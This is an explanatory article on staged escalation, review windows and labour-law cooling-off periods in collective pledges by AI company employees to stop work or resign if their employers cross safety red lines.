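# Staged escalation and review periods in AI employee pledges

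## What an AI employee pledge is and why its trigger might be staged

An AI employee pledge is a promise by people who work at an AI company to make a sacrifice together, such as stopping work or resigning, if a stated condition is met. The condition may be something the company does, for instance releasing a model that failed a safety test, or it may be that enough colleagues have made the same promise. In the simplest version, the employees must act as soon as the condition is met. In a staged version, a suspected breach first leads to a warning, a demand for explanation or a fixed review period, and the employees stop work or resign only if the matter is still unresolved at the end.

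As of December 2026, no staged pledge is known to be in force at any AI company. Most evidence on staging therefore comes from theory, experiments, and older institutions with a similar problem, such as labour law.

### From lone resignations to joint promises

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first." Fortune (2026) reported the resignation and noted that such departures are not uncommon in the industry. A single resignation puts little pressure on the company, which can hire a replacement. The person who leaves gives up a salary, any unvested shares (stock that employees receive only if they stay) and whatever influence they had inside the company. Someone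 willing to leave with two hundred colleagues may therefore reasonably decide not to leave alone.

A conditional pledge, which binds only if a stated condition is met, is one way around this. In March 2026, the protest group Stop the AI Race asked AI companies for a simple one, demanding that every chief executive commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same (SFist, 2026). A company could accept that demand without any risk of pausing alone.

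If a pledge takes effect only once enough people sign, economists call it an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only once a project reaches its target work this way. The minimum number of signatories is the floor. If the floor is 200, the pledge binds nobody until the 200th person signs, and then it binds all 200. An employee can therefore sign without having to guess whether enough others will.

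Signing before the floor is reached still carries one risk, that the employer may find out, so designers of such schemes tend to keep names secret until then. One model is Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that puts a lawyer in touch only after enough people have named the same person. Choosing the floor is harder, because a low one is easy to reach but also easy for management to dismiss, while a high one may never be reached. A head count is also a crude measure in a field where a few people are very hard to replace, since ten of them might worry an executive more than a hundred others.

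The other basic term is the red line, the company conduct that the pledge is meant to prevent or respond to. Judging whether the company has crossed a red line can be harder than counting signatures, because it may depend on facts that only a few employees can see and on how people interpret wording drafted months earlier.

The closest thing to a real test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The LessWrong user orthonormal, who later tracked departures among the signers, recorded leaked counts of 505, 667 and 702 signatures before a reported final figure of 737 out of 770 employees. Altman returned within days, and nobody had to carry out the threat. The episode shows that a threat of joint resignation can make a company act very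 fast, but the signers had two advantages that people who sign a safety pledge would probably lack. Microsoft had jobs waiting, so they risked little by leaving, and nobody disputed the facts, since the board had announced the dismissal itself.

### What employees had organized by late 2026

The largest public action by AI employees in 2026 was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", released on July 28. Its first 1,134 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." By mid-August the letter had 1,376 signers, according to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026). The piece overstated the request by presenting the letter as a call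 to slow development until humans can be sure of controlling the models. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it more accurately as a request for mechanisms that could be used later.

The letter is not a pledge, because the signers promised nothing about their own conduct, and it is little evidence of how many of them would stop work. Signing a statement that your own chief executive has signed carries very little risk at work. Even so, a copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 267 anonymous signers and 867 named ones. If nearly a quarter of the signers of such a mild request preferred to hide their names, an organizer collecting promises to walk out should expect to need much stronger secrecy.

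The letter did show why so many proposals cover more than one company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI's builders that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Google staff had faced the same problem that spring, after the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Fortune (2026) pointed out that Google could answer its critics by noting that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted similar terms.

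The Google dispute also produced the most developed attempt at organizing. In May 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in the United Kingdom voted to unionize, which Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes as a first for a frontier AI company. They wanted an independent ethics body, a commitment against technology built mainly to injure people, and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work likely to improve core products significantly but continue minor updates to avoid detection. More than 600 Google employees had recently tried a milder method, a letter against the classified work, but the deal went through anyway. In November the essayist Scott Alexander publicly argued that AI employees should organize.

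Lovely's title refers to another pressure on all these efforts. Companies depend on their researchers now, but they are trying to automate AI research, and the researchers' bargaining power would shrink as the companies succeed. This is mainly a reason to recruit pledge signers early. It is also a reason against a review period, but a weak one if the period lasts days or weeks.

### Two proposals for a pledge that binds

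The most exact wording so far is in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk. Each researcher would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed the same statement. The post leaves K and N unspecified, and lab employees would first be surveyed to find out whether any version is acceptable to them. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

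A signatory could "walk away" by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but refusing everything except safety projects. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organizers would publish the names only if the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show a running count of signatories at each lab, with the labs' names disguised. People could revoke their pledge if their circumstances changed, and should do so if they left the lab they worked at when they signed.

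Each lab must reach the floor of N signatures separately, so the lab with the fewest signatures determines whether the pledge takes effect. The post illustrates its website with counts of 27, 98 and 125. If those were the only labs and N were 50, none of the 250 signatories would be bound. The rule protects signatories from halting their own lab while a competitor carries on. One reader of the post thought this protection necessary, because they estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would achieve little without them. But the rule also lets any one lab block the scheme. The Chinese labs are the most likely to do so, since their researchers may face government scrutiny as well as the loss of a job, and the post leaves open whether a version without them would be worth having.

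A later proposal on the same forum considered a union but settled on a shared agreement to resign if the company crossed specified red lines. American law requires a company to bargain with a union over wages, hours and other terms of employment, which probably does not cover decisions about which models to build. The law also excludes supervisors, and some research leads would count as supervisors. Under the proposed agreement, all signatories would accept the same text, because an employer can take one agreement with many names far more seriously than hundreds of slightly different personal vows. An outside party would keep the signatures confidential and tell the company only how many there were. That party might also decide whether the company had crossed a red line.

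Drafting the red lines is the hard part of this scheme. Nobody will give up millions of dollars in unvested equity over one odd laboratory test result, so a threat to resign over something trivial isn't credible. A line drawn at catastrophe may be crossed only when resignations no longer help. Wherever the line falls, a company that cares little about safety can study the wording and stop just short of it. Letting an outsider decide whether a line has been crossed may not remove the difficulty, since the outsider would have to find out what happened inside a secretive company and decide what the words mean.

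The two schemes have different triggers. In the first, the researchers would stop once enough of them had agreed to, regardless of what their employers had done. The only possible mistake is a miscount, for example if someone outside the labs managed to sign. (The post concedes that every method of checking a work email address carries some risk.) The resignation agreement is triggered by conduct, which people can misjudge in good faith.

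Neither scheme sets a period between trigger and action. Under the walkout pledge, running tallies would give signatories and management some notice that the floor was close, but there is no start date and no step for a lab or government to respond before the walkout began. The resignation agreement has no deadline for the outside party's ruling, no right of reply for the company, and no date by which people must leave.

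No public proposal for a collective pledge appears to include a fixed review period. Two later suggestions concern individuals acting on their own judgement. The blogger lovkush argued in 2026 that lab employees, especially those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", are obliged to state their red lines publicly and regularly and to say whether they would leave. In September, participants in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* considered refusing harmful work until the company fires you. One of them expected that most companies would quietly sideline such a person and avoid creating a martyr.

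### Why put time between trigger and action

Suppose a pledge's red line forbids the company to let a new model run freely on its research servers before outside evaluators have tested it. An engineer then finds logs that seem to show this happening. The logs may record a real breach or a restricted trial that the pledge allows, or the evaluators may have finished the week before without anyone telling the engineer's team. At this point there is only a suspected crossing, meaning an apparent breach that nobody has confirmed.

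Under a one-step trigger, the signatories take full action, the resignation or work stoppage they promised, based on the logs. If they have misread the logs, they have acted on a false alarm. If they resigned, the company has lost many of the people who cared most about how it behaves, and those people have lost their pay, equity and bargaining power. Those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out. A work stoppage is easier to reverse, but American employers may permanently replace many kinds of striker, and colleagues who once walked out over a misunderstanding will be slower to do it again. In both cases, the signatories are unlikely to be able to act effectively a second time.

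The risk of resigning over a false alarm can weaken a pledge before anyone resigns. Employees who worry about having to resign over an ambiguous log file may decline to sign, or may sign and then hesitate when the time comes. A company that expects them to hesitate has less reason to respect the red line. A staged trigger asks less of employees early on, when they know least. The first step might be only a written question to management, or partial action, such as refusing work on the disputed project alone. Some writers use yellow lines for the early steps, which call for serious reconsideration, and keep red lines for departure. A review window then provides a fixed period between suspicion and resignation for gathering facts and seeking a remedy.

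A review period would be fairly modest in value for a pledge triggered by the number of signatories. The organizers could check the count, and governments could respond before the halt began. It matters far more for a pledge triggered by conduct, because the signatories need time to learn whether the event they promised to respond to took place.

A review period also gives the company time. While the signatories wait for an explanation, managers can press individuals to withdraw or finish what they were doing. A real breach may then pass without full action, which is a missed crossing. Google's employees experienced something like this in the spring. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," the researcher Alex Turner said after the Pentagon deal, according to Fortune. Google had not agreed to a standstill, an obligation to hold off on the disputed act during talks, so two months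 of internal argument did not prevent it from going ahead.

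## The stages from first suspicion to full action

A full ladder has six stages. A signatory logs a suspected crossing, the group sends a private warning and then a written demand for explanation, a review window runs, and the signatories take partial action and then full action. No group of AI employees is known to have adopted such a ladder, so the stages below are based on reasoning rather than practice. The descriptions use the earlier example of an engineer who finds logs that seem to show an untested model running freely on the company's research servers.

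The evidence required should rise with the harm that a mistake would do. Suppose a step does good B if the company has crossed the red line and harm C if it has not. The step is worth taking when the probability of a crossing is above C/(B + C). If a private question would do 19 times as much good when justified as harm when mistaken, 5% confidence is enough to ask it. If a mistaken mass resignation would do three times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the signatories should be at least 75% sure. Nobody can measure B and C precisely, but a single standard of proof for every stage would clearly be wrong, because people would either resign too readily or ask questions too late.

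### The six stages

Logging starts when any signatory reasonably suspects a breach. The signatory writes down what they saw in the logs, when, and which part of the pledge the event seems to breach. The dated note goes to whoever holds the signatories' names, perhaps a law firm. The signatory should not copy the logs, since taking confidential files could be grounds for dismissal. This stage takes one person about an hour and costs the company nothing. It ends when someone finds an innocent explanation, or when a second signatory with direct knowledge agrees that the company should answer for what the note describes.

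That agreement starts the private warning. The law firm tells a senior executive what the group suspects, without giving names. The company can then correct a mistake without public embarrassment. The signatories take a larger risk, because leaving out the engineer's name gives little protection if only nine people can read those logs. The warning stage ends when the company offers an explanation that fits the logs, fixes the problem, or lets a short deadline pass.

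If the deadline passes or the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, the group sends a written demand. The group's evidence must now be specific enough for the company to disprove, so it has to name a model, a date and a clause of the pledge. The company has to commit to an account that later evidence may contradict, and the signatories are now in an open dispute with their employer. This stage ends when the company replies or a second deadline passes.

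The review window should open on the day the company receives the demand, so managers cannot delay it by staying silent. Opening the window needs no stronger evidence than the demand did, because its purpose is to gather stronger evidence. The signatories have to stay united while managers know about the dispute. The company loses time only if it accepts a standstill. The window closes on a set date, or earlier if the company fixes the problem or the group withdraws the allegation.

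Partial action can start during the review period if the company refuses a standstill, or at the end of the period if the company has repaired only some of the damage. By this point the signatories should think a breach more likely than not. Those who work on the disputed model refuse to keep working on it, but carry on with their other duties, until the company fixes the problem or the group moves to full action. The company loses progress on one project or has to find other people to do the work.

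This step can be more dangerous for signatories than it looks, because American labour law generally does not protect employees who refuse part of the job while staying at work on full pay. A company may be able to dismiss them for this, though it could not dismiss them for a complete strike over pay. The risk is also uneven. If 15 of 120 signatories work on the disputed model, those 15 identify themselves by refusing, while the other 105 risk nothing unless they have promised not to take over the work.

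Full action needs the strongest evidence, and the pledge should name in advance the person or panel who will judge it. Full action starts when the window has closed, the crossing is confirmed and unrepaired, and the number of signatories is still at or above the floor. The company loses many skilled people at once. Signatories can also give up a lot, even if they joined recently. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resignation came two months before any equity would have vested. A resignation is usually permanent, but a work stoppage ends when the company meets a condition, so the pledge has to state that condition.

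### Warning only, window only or full ladder

A pledge does not need all six stages. Two simpler designs are a warning with nothing promised after it, and a fixed window that leads straight to resignation. The table shows how each would apply to the engineer's logs.

| Design | The engineer misread the logs | Real breach, and managers are willing to fix it | Real breach, and managers intend to continue |
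|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | The company explains, and nobody loses much | The company fixes it | The company ignores the warning, and the crossing is missed |
| Fixed window only | The company explains, but only after a formal threat | The company fixes it before the deadline | Signatories resign at the deadline, by which time the act may be complete |
| Full ladder | A private question settles it | The company fixes it quietly | Refusals slow the project during the window, and resignation follows if they fail |

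The warning is the easiest design to sign and the weakest. It is roughly what Google's employees had in the spring of 2026, when their letter against classified work did not stop the Pentagon deal. A fixed window is simple because it has one date to remember and no intermediate decisions for the group to get wrong, but all the pressure on the company comes on the last day.

A full ladder applies pressure earlier, but each stage adds a decision the signatories may fail to make and a procedure the company can dispute. Six week-long stages would also give the company six weeks before full action. The best version lets stages overlap and moves from one to the next automatically unless someone stops it. The group must also follow through on its warnings. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, the forum post that proposed a shared resignation agreement, observes that a threat to quit is less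 convincing the second time, if the employee stayed after the company first crossed the line. A ladder with three "final" warnings would therefore be worse than a single deadline.

If none of the signatories works on the disputed project, they have no specific work to refuse, and staged escalation is little more than a private warning followed by a fixed review period. That is still better than the review period alone, since the warning takes only a few days and might settle an honest misunderstanding.

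### Why a small first sanction can work

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In 1990 she set out eight features common to the arrangements that had lasted, some of them for centuries. One was graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Ostrom described this finding as a puzzle in her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009). She had researched policing for fifteen years and knew the economic view that a penalty deters only if the expected cost of offending exceeds the gain. In many of these communities, the first penalty was far too small for that.

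Ostrom argued that the first penalty works mainly as information. Someone who has broken a rule, perhaps by mistake or in a bad year, learns that others noticed and would probably notice again, but also that the neighbours still trust them and want only a token acknowledgement. The rest of the community learns that someone is checking. Most people in such a system will limit their own use only while they believe that others are doing the same, so an offence that passes without comment can start a general decline.

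The evidence for graduated sanctions is reasonably good where people manage a shared resource. Michael Cox, a graduate student, coded 33 papers that had tested Ostrom's principles, and 24 of them were moderately or highly supportive. That count covers all the principles together, not graduated sanctions alone. Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens tested graduated sanctions more directly, in a laboratory game in which participants shared a resource and could punish one another. Graduated punishment did better than strict punishment in the long term, according to collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning* (2023).

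An AI company differs from a fishing village in most of the ways Ostrom thought important. The villagers help make the rules, choose the monitors or do the monitoring themselves, and settle disputes cheaply and locally, and the government at least partly recognizes their right to organize. Signatories write a red line that the company has not accepted, and their employer controls the logs and can dismiss the person who read them. A villager who ignores a small fine must also keep living among the people who imposed it, whereas an executive who ignores an engineer's warning may never meet that engineer.

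The informational part of the theory still applies in this setting. A private warning lets executives know that someone noticed, which is useful if the breach was an accident or if one team acted without their knowledge. The warning does little if the executives ordered the act themselves. Ostrom's principle may better fit the signatories' dealings with one another, for instance when one of them quietly keeps working on a project that the group has agreed to refuse.

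### The enforcement pyramid and its missing middle

The other main theory comes from business regulation, where one side does have power over the other. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, John Braithwaite described an "enforcement pyramid" in which a regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of a licence and its revocation. The regulator moves up only when the previous step fails and becomes lenient again when the firm cooperates, so most activity takes place at the bottom. Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), and *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their model arguably the most influential recent one of regulatory enforcement.

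Braithwaite's argument assumes that executives sometimes act for profit and sometimes from a sense of responsibility. Executives acting for profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, but one that mostly punishes will destroy their sense of responsibility. Heavy punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which leads to longer and more specific rules. Braithwaite thought persuasion was especially important in industries where technology changes faster than the rules can, which describes AI well.

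Braithwaite's most useful point for a pledge is that a regulator's threats have little credibility when it has only one serious power. An agency whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will almost never use it, because it is out of proportion to nearly every offence, and stations know this. A regulator with several intermediate penalties can respond in proportion, and the firm has more reason to cooperate at the start.

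A resignation pledge has the same problem in a worse form, because signatories who resign have used up their influence, while an agency that revokes a licence still exists afterwards. One commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* called resignation a "nuclear bomb" strategy for this reason, and added that softer options such as talking to senior managers don't seem to change much. If that is right, employees have very little between those softer options and resignation.

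Besides taking partial action, signatories can fill the gap by bringing in other people. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that regulation needs third parties because money will otherwise corrupt a relationship between only the state and business. Braithwaite proposed that poor countries facing powerful corporations use "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in allies instead of relying on its own penalties. Signatories are in a similar position, and could inform the board first, then an outside evaluator or a government regulator, and then employees at other labs. Each step would add pressure without requiring anyone to resign.

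Speaking to outsiders carries legal risk, however. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google DeepMind's contracts for researchers forbade them from ever expressing negative opinions about the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military work, published the terms, and the company is now looking to amend them. If an escalation plan depends on outside allies, a lawyer should therefore check each disclosure before anyone has to make it in a hurry.

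Braithwaite also suggested that a harsher final penalty makes mild steps work better. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, those with enormous powers hardly ever used them, though the data could not show whether they achieved more than the others. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, restricts the claim. It cites findings by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. Mass resignation is nonviolent, so these findings are no reason to avoid promising it, but they suggest that signatories would gain nothing by threatening something more destructive, such as sabotage.

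Google's history gives some support to the pyramid. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a military AI contract, several resigned, and Google abandoned the work. The 2026 letter had far fewer signers and failed. Visible resignations may have made the 2018 petition more persuasive, but employees also had less power by 2026. They told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened them. Steinhorn's interviewees thought DeepMind's London researchers were an exception, because they are hard to replace and the company has avoided layoffs there for years.

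### Lines that AI employees have drawn

Some suggestions from AI staff and commentators already separate a mild response from a drastic one. In a debate over whether anyone should work at a frontier lab, one commentator proposed that employees publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would reconsider working there, and red lines, at which they would leave. These commitments were meant to guard against slow changes in the employee's judgement, since salary and friendships at work make it easier to excuse each new step. In a collective pledge, crossing a yellow line could open the review window, and crossing a red line could require full action once the group had confirmed the facts.

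An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has published a sample of their conditions for quitting. Some are "hard", triggered by a specified event, and others are "soft", left to the employee's best judgement. The employee resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The conditions include concluding that Anthropic is bad for the world overall, losing trust in the integrity of its leaders, and seeing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board, abolished without a good replacement. They also include a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety policy, or misleading the public about it.

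Anthropic later issued a third version of that policy, and critics asked whether the line had been crossed. The employee answered that updating a policy is completely different from violating it, and that the new version was a better response to the situation. One critic replied that most people had probably understood the earlier policy as a promise not to do certain things, with no exception for a public change of mind. Both sides agreed that the policy had changed but disagreed about what the line meant, so a review window spent looking for more facts would not have resolved the dispute. A collective pledge needs to state whether an amendment to company policy can count as a crossing, or name someone to decide.

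The employee also gave concrete examples of violations, such as knowingly misleading content in a risk report or retaliation against someone who reports noncompliance. These are much better triggers for a group because several people can check them against evidence. Soft criteria such as lost trust suit a yellow line, where the next step is only to reconsider.

Another Anthropic researcher doubted that public red lines would achieve anything. According to lovkush, who recounts the conversation from memory, the researcher predicted that people would copy a standard statement just to tick a box, with no consequences. lovkush then suggested that employees reflect every six months and publish whether they had decided to stay or leave, and later offered a regular private conversation instead. The researcher seemed to accept that this would be useful but didn't commit to it. Regular reflection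 could catch gradual changes that no single event reveals, so it would complement a ladder well.

The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London is the closest thing to staged escalation in practice at an AI lab. In a May 2026 letter, the workers gave management 10 working days to recognize two unions or agree to mediated negotiations, and said that a formal legal process would follow, according to Nolan. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined recognition around the deadline but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union officer complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated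 them as box-ticking, while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith.

This escalation continued because its next step did not need Google's consent. Getting from the letter to the application took about six months, and nothing in the procedure obliged Google to suspend its military contracts in the meantime. A pledge that copied this procedure would need a much shorter timetable and should say which executive must respond.

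The campaign could also make partial action safer. If a collective agreement included the right of refusal that the organizers want, refusing a project would become a contractual right instead of possible misconduct. Steinhorn reports management's legal position that bargaining covers only matters such as hours and holiday pay. If the union wins this point, London staff will have a middle step that most AI employees lack.

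### An illustrative clause

The following clause is invented for illustration. It assumes 120 signatories, a floor of 80, a law firm that holds the names and a three-person panel that the signatories chose when they signed.

> A signatory who suspects the company has crossed the red line sends the law firm a dated note of what they saw, without company documents. If a second signatory with direct knowledge supports the note, the firm privately warns the company's chief legal officer. If the company has not resolved the matter within three working days, any 12 signatories may instruct the firm to send a written demand for an explanation and a standstill. A 14-day review window opens when the company receives the demand. If the company does not agree to the standstill within two days, and the panel thinks the company more likely than not crossed the line, signatories on the disputed project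 stop work on it and the others refuse to replace them. If the panel finds by the end of the window that the company crossed the line and has not repaired the breach, every signatory resigns within seven days. If the panel has not ruled by then, the window extends once, by seven days, after which the signatories resign unless a majority votes against resigning. If the disputed act cannot be undone, the firm sends the warning and the demand together, and the panel rules within 48 hours. A signatory may withdraw at any time by telling the firm, and if fewer than 80 remain, the pledge binds nobody.

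Step 2 requires a second signatory to guard against one person's misreading, and step 3 requires 12 so that the company can see the concern has spread beyond the team that found the logs. The whole group takes part in step 4 by promising not to replace colleagues, although the people on the project still take most of the risk. The 14-day window and the default after it are examples, and a different red line might need different ones.

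The panel is the weakest part of the design. Because the notes contain no company documents, the panel's ruling may depend heavily on what the company chooses to show it. The floor on signatories is another weak point. With 120 signatories, the company can cancel the pledge by persuading 41 of them to withdraw, and the company has at least two weeks to try unless the panel rules early.

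## Cooling-off periods in labour law and their effect on strikes

Labour law has long imposed delays between a dispute and a strike. During a cooling-off period, the law forbids or suspends strikes and usually also lockouts, in which an employer shuts its workers out. Notice rules only require a union to announce a strike some days ahead. Both delay workers, but a cooling-off period usually restrains the employer too, while a notice rule gives the employer time to prepare.

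| Rule | Length | Who starts the clock | What each side may not do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Taft-Hartley emergency procedure | Up to 80 days | A federal court, at the president's request | The union may not strike and the employer may not lock out | Both sides are free to act, and the president reports to Congress |
| US National Labor Relations Act, section 8(d) | 60 days, or until the contract expires if that is later | Whichever side wants to end or change the contract | Neither may strike, lock out or depart from the contract | Both sides are free to act |
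| US National Labor Relations Act, section 8(g), health care only | 10 days | The union | The union may not strike or picket; the employer has no matching duty | The strike may begin at the announced time |
| US Railway Labor Act | 30 days after mediation fails, and usually up to 60 more if the president appoints an emergency board | The National Mediation Board, then the president | Neither may strike, lock out or change the disputed conditions | Both sides are free to act unless Congress imposes terms |
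| Canada Labour Code | 21 days, plus 72 hours' notice | The end of government conciliation starts the 21 days; the side that plans to act gives the notice | Neither may strike or lock out, and the employer may not change terms during the 21 days | A strike or lockout may begin |
| UK notice of industrial action | 10 days (14 before February 18, 2026) | The union, after winning a ballot | The union may not start; the employer has no matching duty | The action may begin |

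### How the periods work

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 created the best-known American cooling-off period. A president who believes that a strike or lockout across much of an industry would "imperil the national health or safety" can appoint a board of inquiry to report the facts, and can then direct the attorney general to ask a federal court to forbid the stoppage. The U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* then requires both sides to make every effort to settle with the help of federal mediators, though neither has to accept a mediator's proposal. After 60 days the board reports each side's position and the employer's last offer. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees most private-sector labour law, has 15 days to hold a secret ballot on that offer and five more to certify the result. After these 80 days, the attorney general must ask the court to lift its order, and the workers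 can then strike even if the dispute is unresolved.

The procedure's first use followed these steps closely. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969), the president appointed a board on March 5, 1948, to investigate a dispute over pay and sick leave at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in Tennessee. The board reported ten days later, and a court issued the injunction on March 19. After a second report in May, the workers rejected the employer's last offer by 771 votes to 26. The court lifted the injunction on June 11, and the two sides agreed on a contract four days later without a strike.

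Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act sets a more routine period, which applies whenever a union and an employer already have a contract. The side that wants to end or change the contract must give 60 days' notice, and both sides must keep to the existing terms in the meantime. Workers who strike too early lose the act's protection, so their employer can dismiss them.

Health care has additional rules because a sudden strike could harm patients. A union must give a hospital 10 days' notice of a strike or picket, which leaves time to move patients or bring in temporary staff. If a stoppage would seriously disrupt care in the area, the director of the federal mediation service can also appoint a board of inquiry, which has 15 days to report. Neither side may change existing conditions until 15 days after the report. This month-long freeze is closer to the review window an AI pledge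 might use than the 80-day injunction is. The board can also recommend a settlement, which a Taft-Hartley board cannot.

The Railway Labor Act covers railways and airlines and does not fix the total length of the dispute process. A side that wants to change pay or working conditions gives 30 days' notice. If the two sides cannot agree, the National Mediation Board can keep them in mediation for as long as it considers this useful. It then offers arbitration, and a refusal starts a 30-day cooling-off period. If the mediation board finds that the dispute threatens to deprive part of the country of "essential transportation service" (Welborn, 2002, *The Railway Labor Act*), the president can appoint an emergency board. The emergency board normally has 30 days to report, and another 30 days must pass after its report.

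The Canada Labour Code covers federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines and telecommunications. A dispute there normally goes through up to 60 days of conciliation, in which an official tries to help the parties agree. A 21-day cooling-off period begins when conciliation ends. A union also needs a recent strike vote, and either side must give 72 hours' notice before a strike or lockout.

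British law has no general cooling-off period, but a union must win a ballot and then give notice before it strikes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cut the notice period from 14 days to 10, effective February 2026, and extended strike mandates from six months to 12. A union can therefore win a vote early and keep the option of striking at 10 days' notice for most of a year. This resembles collecting pledge signatures in advance, except that the ballot must concern an existing dispute.

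### The duty to keep the status quo

A freeze on both sides is only useful if the employer cannot make the disputed change while the workers wait. The US Supreme Court considered this in a 1969 case about the Detroit and Toledo Shore Line Railroad. The company wanted some crews to start work far from their usual terminal, and the union asked for a contract term to prevent it. The company argued that it only had to preserve conditions written into the existing contract, which did not cover where crews started work.

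The Court ruled against the railway, holding that the duty covered actual working conditions, including unwritten ones. It reasoned that a union could not be expected to refrain from striking if the employer was free to make the disputed change. That reasoning is also the best argument for linking a review window to a standstill.

A later rail case created a large exception to this duty. Conrail added drug tests to its routine medical examinations, and its unions argued that this change required bargaining. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that an employer can go ahead if the existing agreement arguably allows the change, and that an arbitrator can settle the meaning later. The employer's reading of the agreement only had to be better than frivolous. An AI company accused of crossing a red line could usually offer a reading that good, so a standstill that lapses whenever the company has a plausible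 defence would be of little use.

Other unionized American employers have a similar but weaker duty. They generally may not change pay, hours or other working conditions on their own until bargaining reaches an impasse. Canada's federal code freezes terms until the 21 days run out. Britain's notice rule adds no freeze, although employers still cannot rewrite individual contracts as they like.

All these duties protect conditions of employment, which do not usually include decisions to train a larger model or sell one to the military, even if the people who do the work object strongly. Even the strictest rule in the table would probably let an AI company do most of what a safety pledge is meant to prevent, so signatories who want a standstill have to ask for one explicitly.

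### Which rules could reach AI staff

American AI employees without a union contract do not have to give notice before they stop work together. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the law protected seven machinists who had been fired for walking out of a bitterly cold Baltimore workshop, because they had acted together over their working conditions. They were protected even though they had no union and had made no specific demand before leaving. AI staff who walked out over unsafe working hours would probably have the same protection. A walkout against the release of a model is much riskier, because the employer can argue that it concerns business policy.

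The Taft-Hartley emergency procedure is the rule most likely to surprise the organizers of a pledge. It can apply to workers without a union, because the act's definition of a strike includes any concerted stoppage of work by employees. If researchers at every leading American lab stopped work at once, a president could argue that the stoppage affected a substantial part of an industry and endangered national safety. This is unlikely, since no president has used the procedure since 2002, but a pledge covering many companies would be more likely to trigger it than a walkout at one company.

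Resignation is harder for a court to stop. Under the same act, it is not illegal for an individual employee to quit, and no court may order an individual to work without consent. A judge might still treat a joint resignation as a strike if everyone involved clearly expected to return once the company gave in. Signatories should therefore promise to resign only if they intend to leave for good, and those who intend to come back should call their action a stoppage.

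If American AI employees formed a union and signed a contract, the 60-day rule would apply to them. Their contract would very probably include a no-strike clause, as most American union contracts do. A union could give AI staff more security but make them slower to act on a safety emergency. The railway rules and the health care notice do not apply to AI companies. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal mostly come under provincial labour law, which has its own waiting periods.

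Britain is different because a union can call a lawful strike even if the employer doesn't recognize the union. The 10-day notice therefore applies to any AI staff whose union organizes the action, whether or not they have a collective contract. Staff who act without a union's backing don't have to give notice, but they lose most of the legal protection against dismissal. Those who resign usually have to serve the notice period in their employment contracts, which may be several months. They stay on the payroll during that time, and the company can try to change their minds.

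### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign at Google DeepMind in London began with a May 2026 ballot in which 98% backed a union. Nolan reported that only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind had voted, so the vote was smaller than many headlines suggested. The bid would cover at least 1,000 people. The workers wanted an ethics body, a right to refuse projects, and the return of a commitment ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, which Google had removed from its website in February 2025.

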